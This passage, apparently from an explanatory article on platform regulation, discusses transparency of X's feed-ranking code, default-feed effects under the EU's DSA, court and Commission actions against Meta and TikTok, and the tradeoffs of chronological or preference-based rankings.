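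Publishing the missing weights would help by showing, for example, how much X values an angry reply compared with a like. But spammers could also use the weights to aim for whatever earns the most points, which is one reason companies treat them as trade secrets. Outsiders would still have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer therefore suggest combining code with tests of the feed's output, since tests can reveal a problem and the code may show its source. Tracing a problem to the code could also matter in court, because the laws that protect platforms from liability for users' posts do not necessarily protect the platforms' own design choices.

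### Letting users choose

The DSA's right to a feed without profiling helps people who know they want one. Most people keep the default. In the X experiment, 76% of participants had done so, although they were active users who could easily switch. If the algorithm shifts opinions by 0.12 SD and the other 24% avoid this completely, the average shift across all users is still 0.09 SD.

Platforms can also make the alternative inconvenient. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen a different one. According to Martin, the Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

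A chronological feed also has drawbacks. In the Meta studies, it contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, and many people seem to have found it less interesting. Letting people choose among several rankings, as Bluesky does, may suit more of them, but only if they compare the rankings.

Changing the default would reach people who never open their settings. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users ask for and to stop relying on how long they watch. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. These changes may not improve feeds. In Milli's experiment, ranking by stated preference reduced anger mainly by removing the reader's political opponents from the feed.
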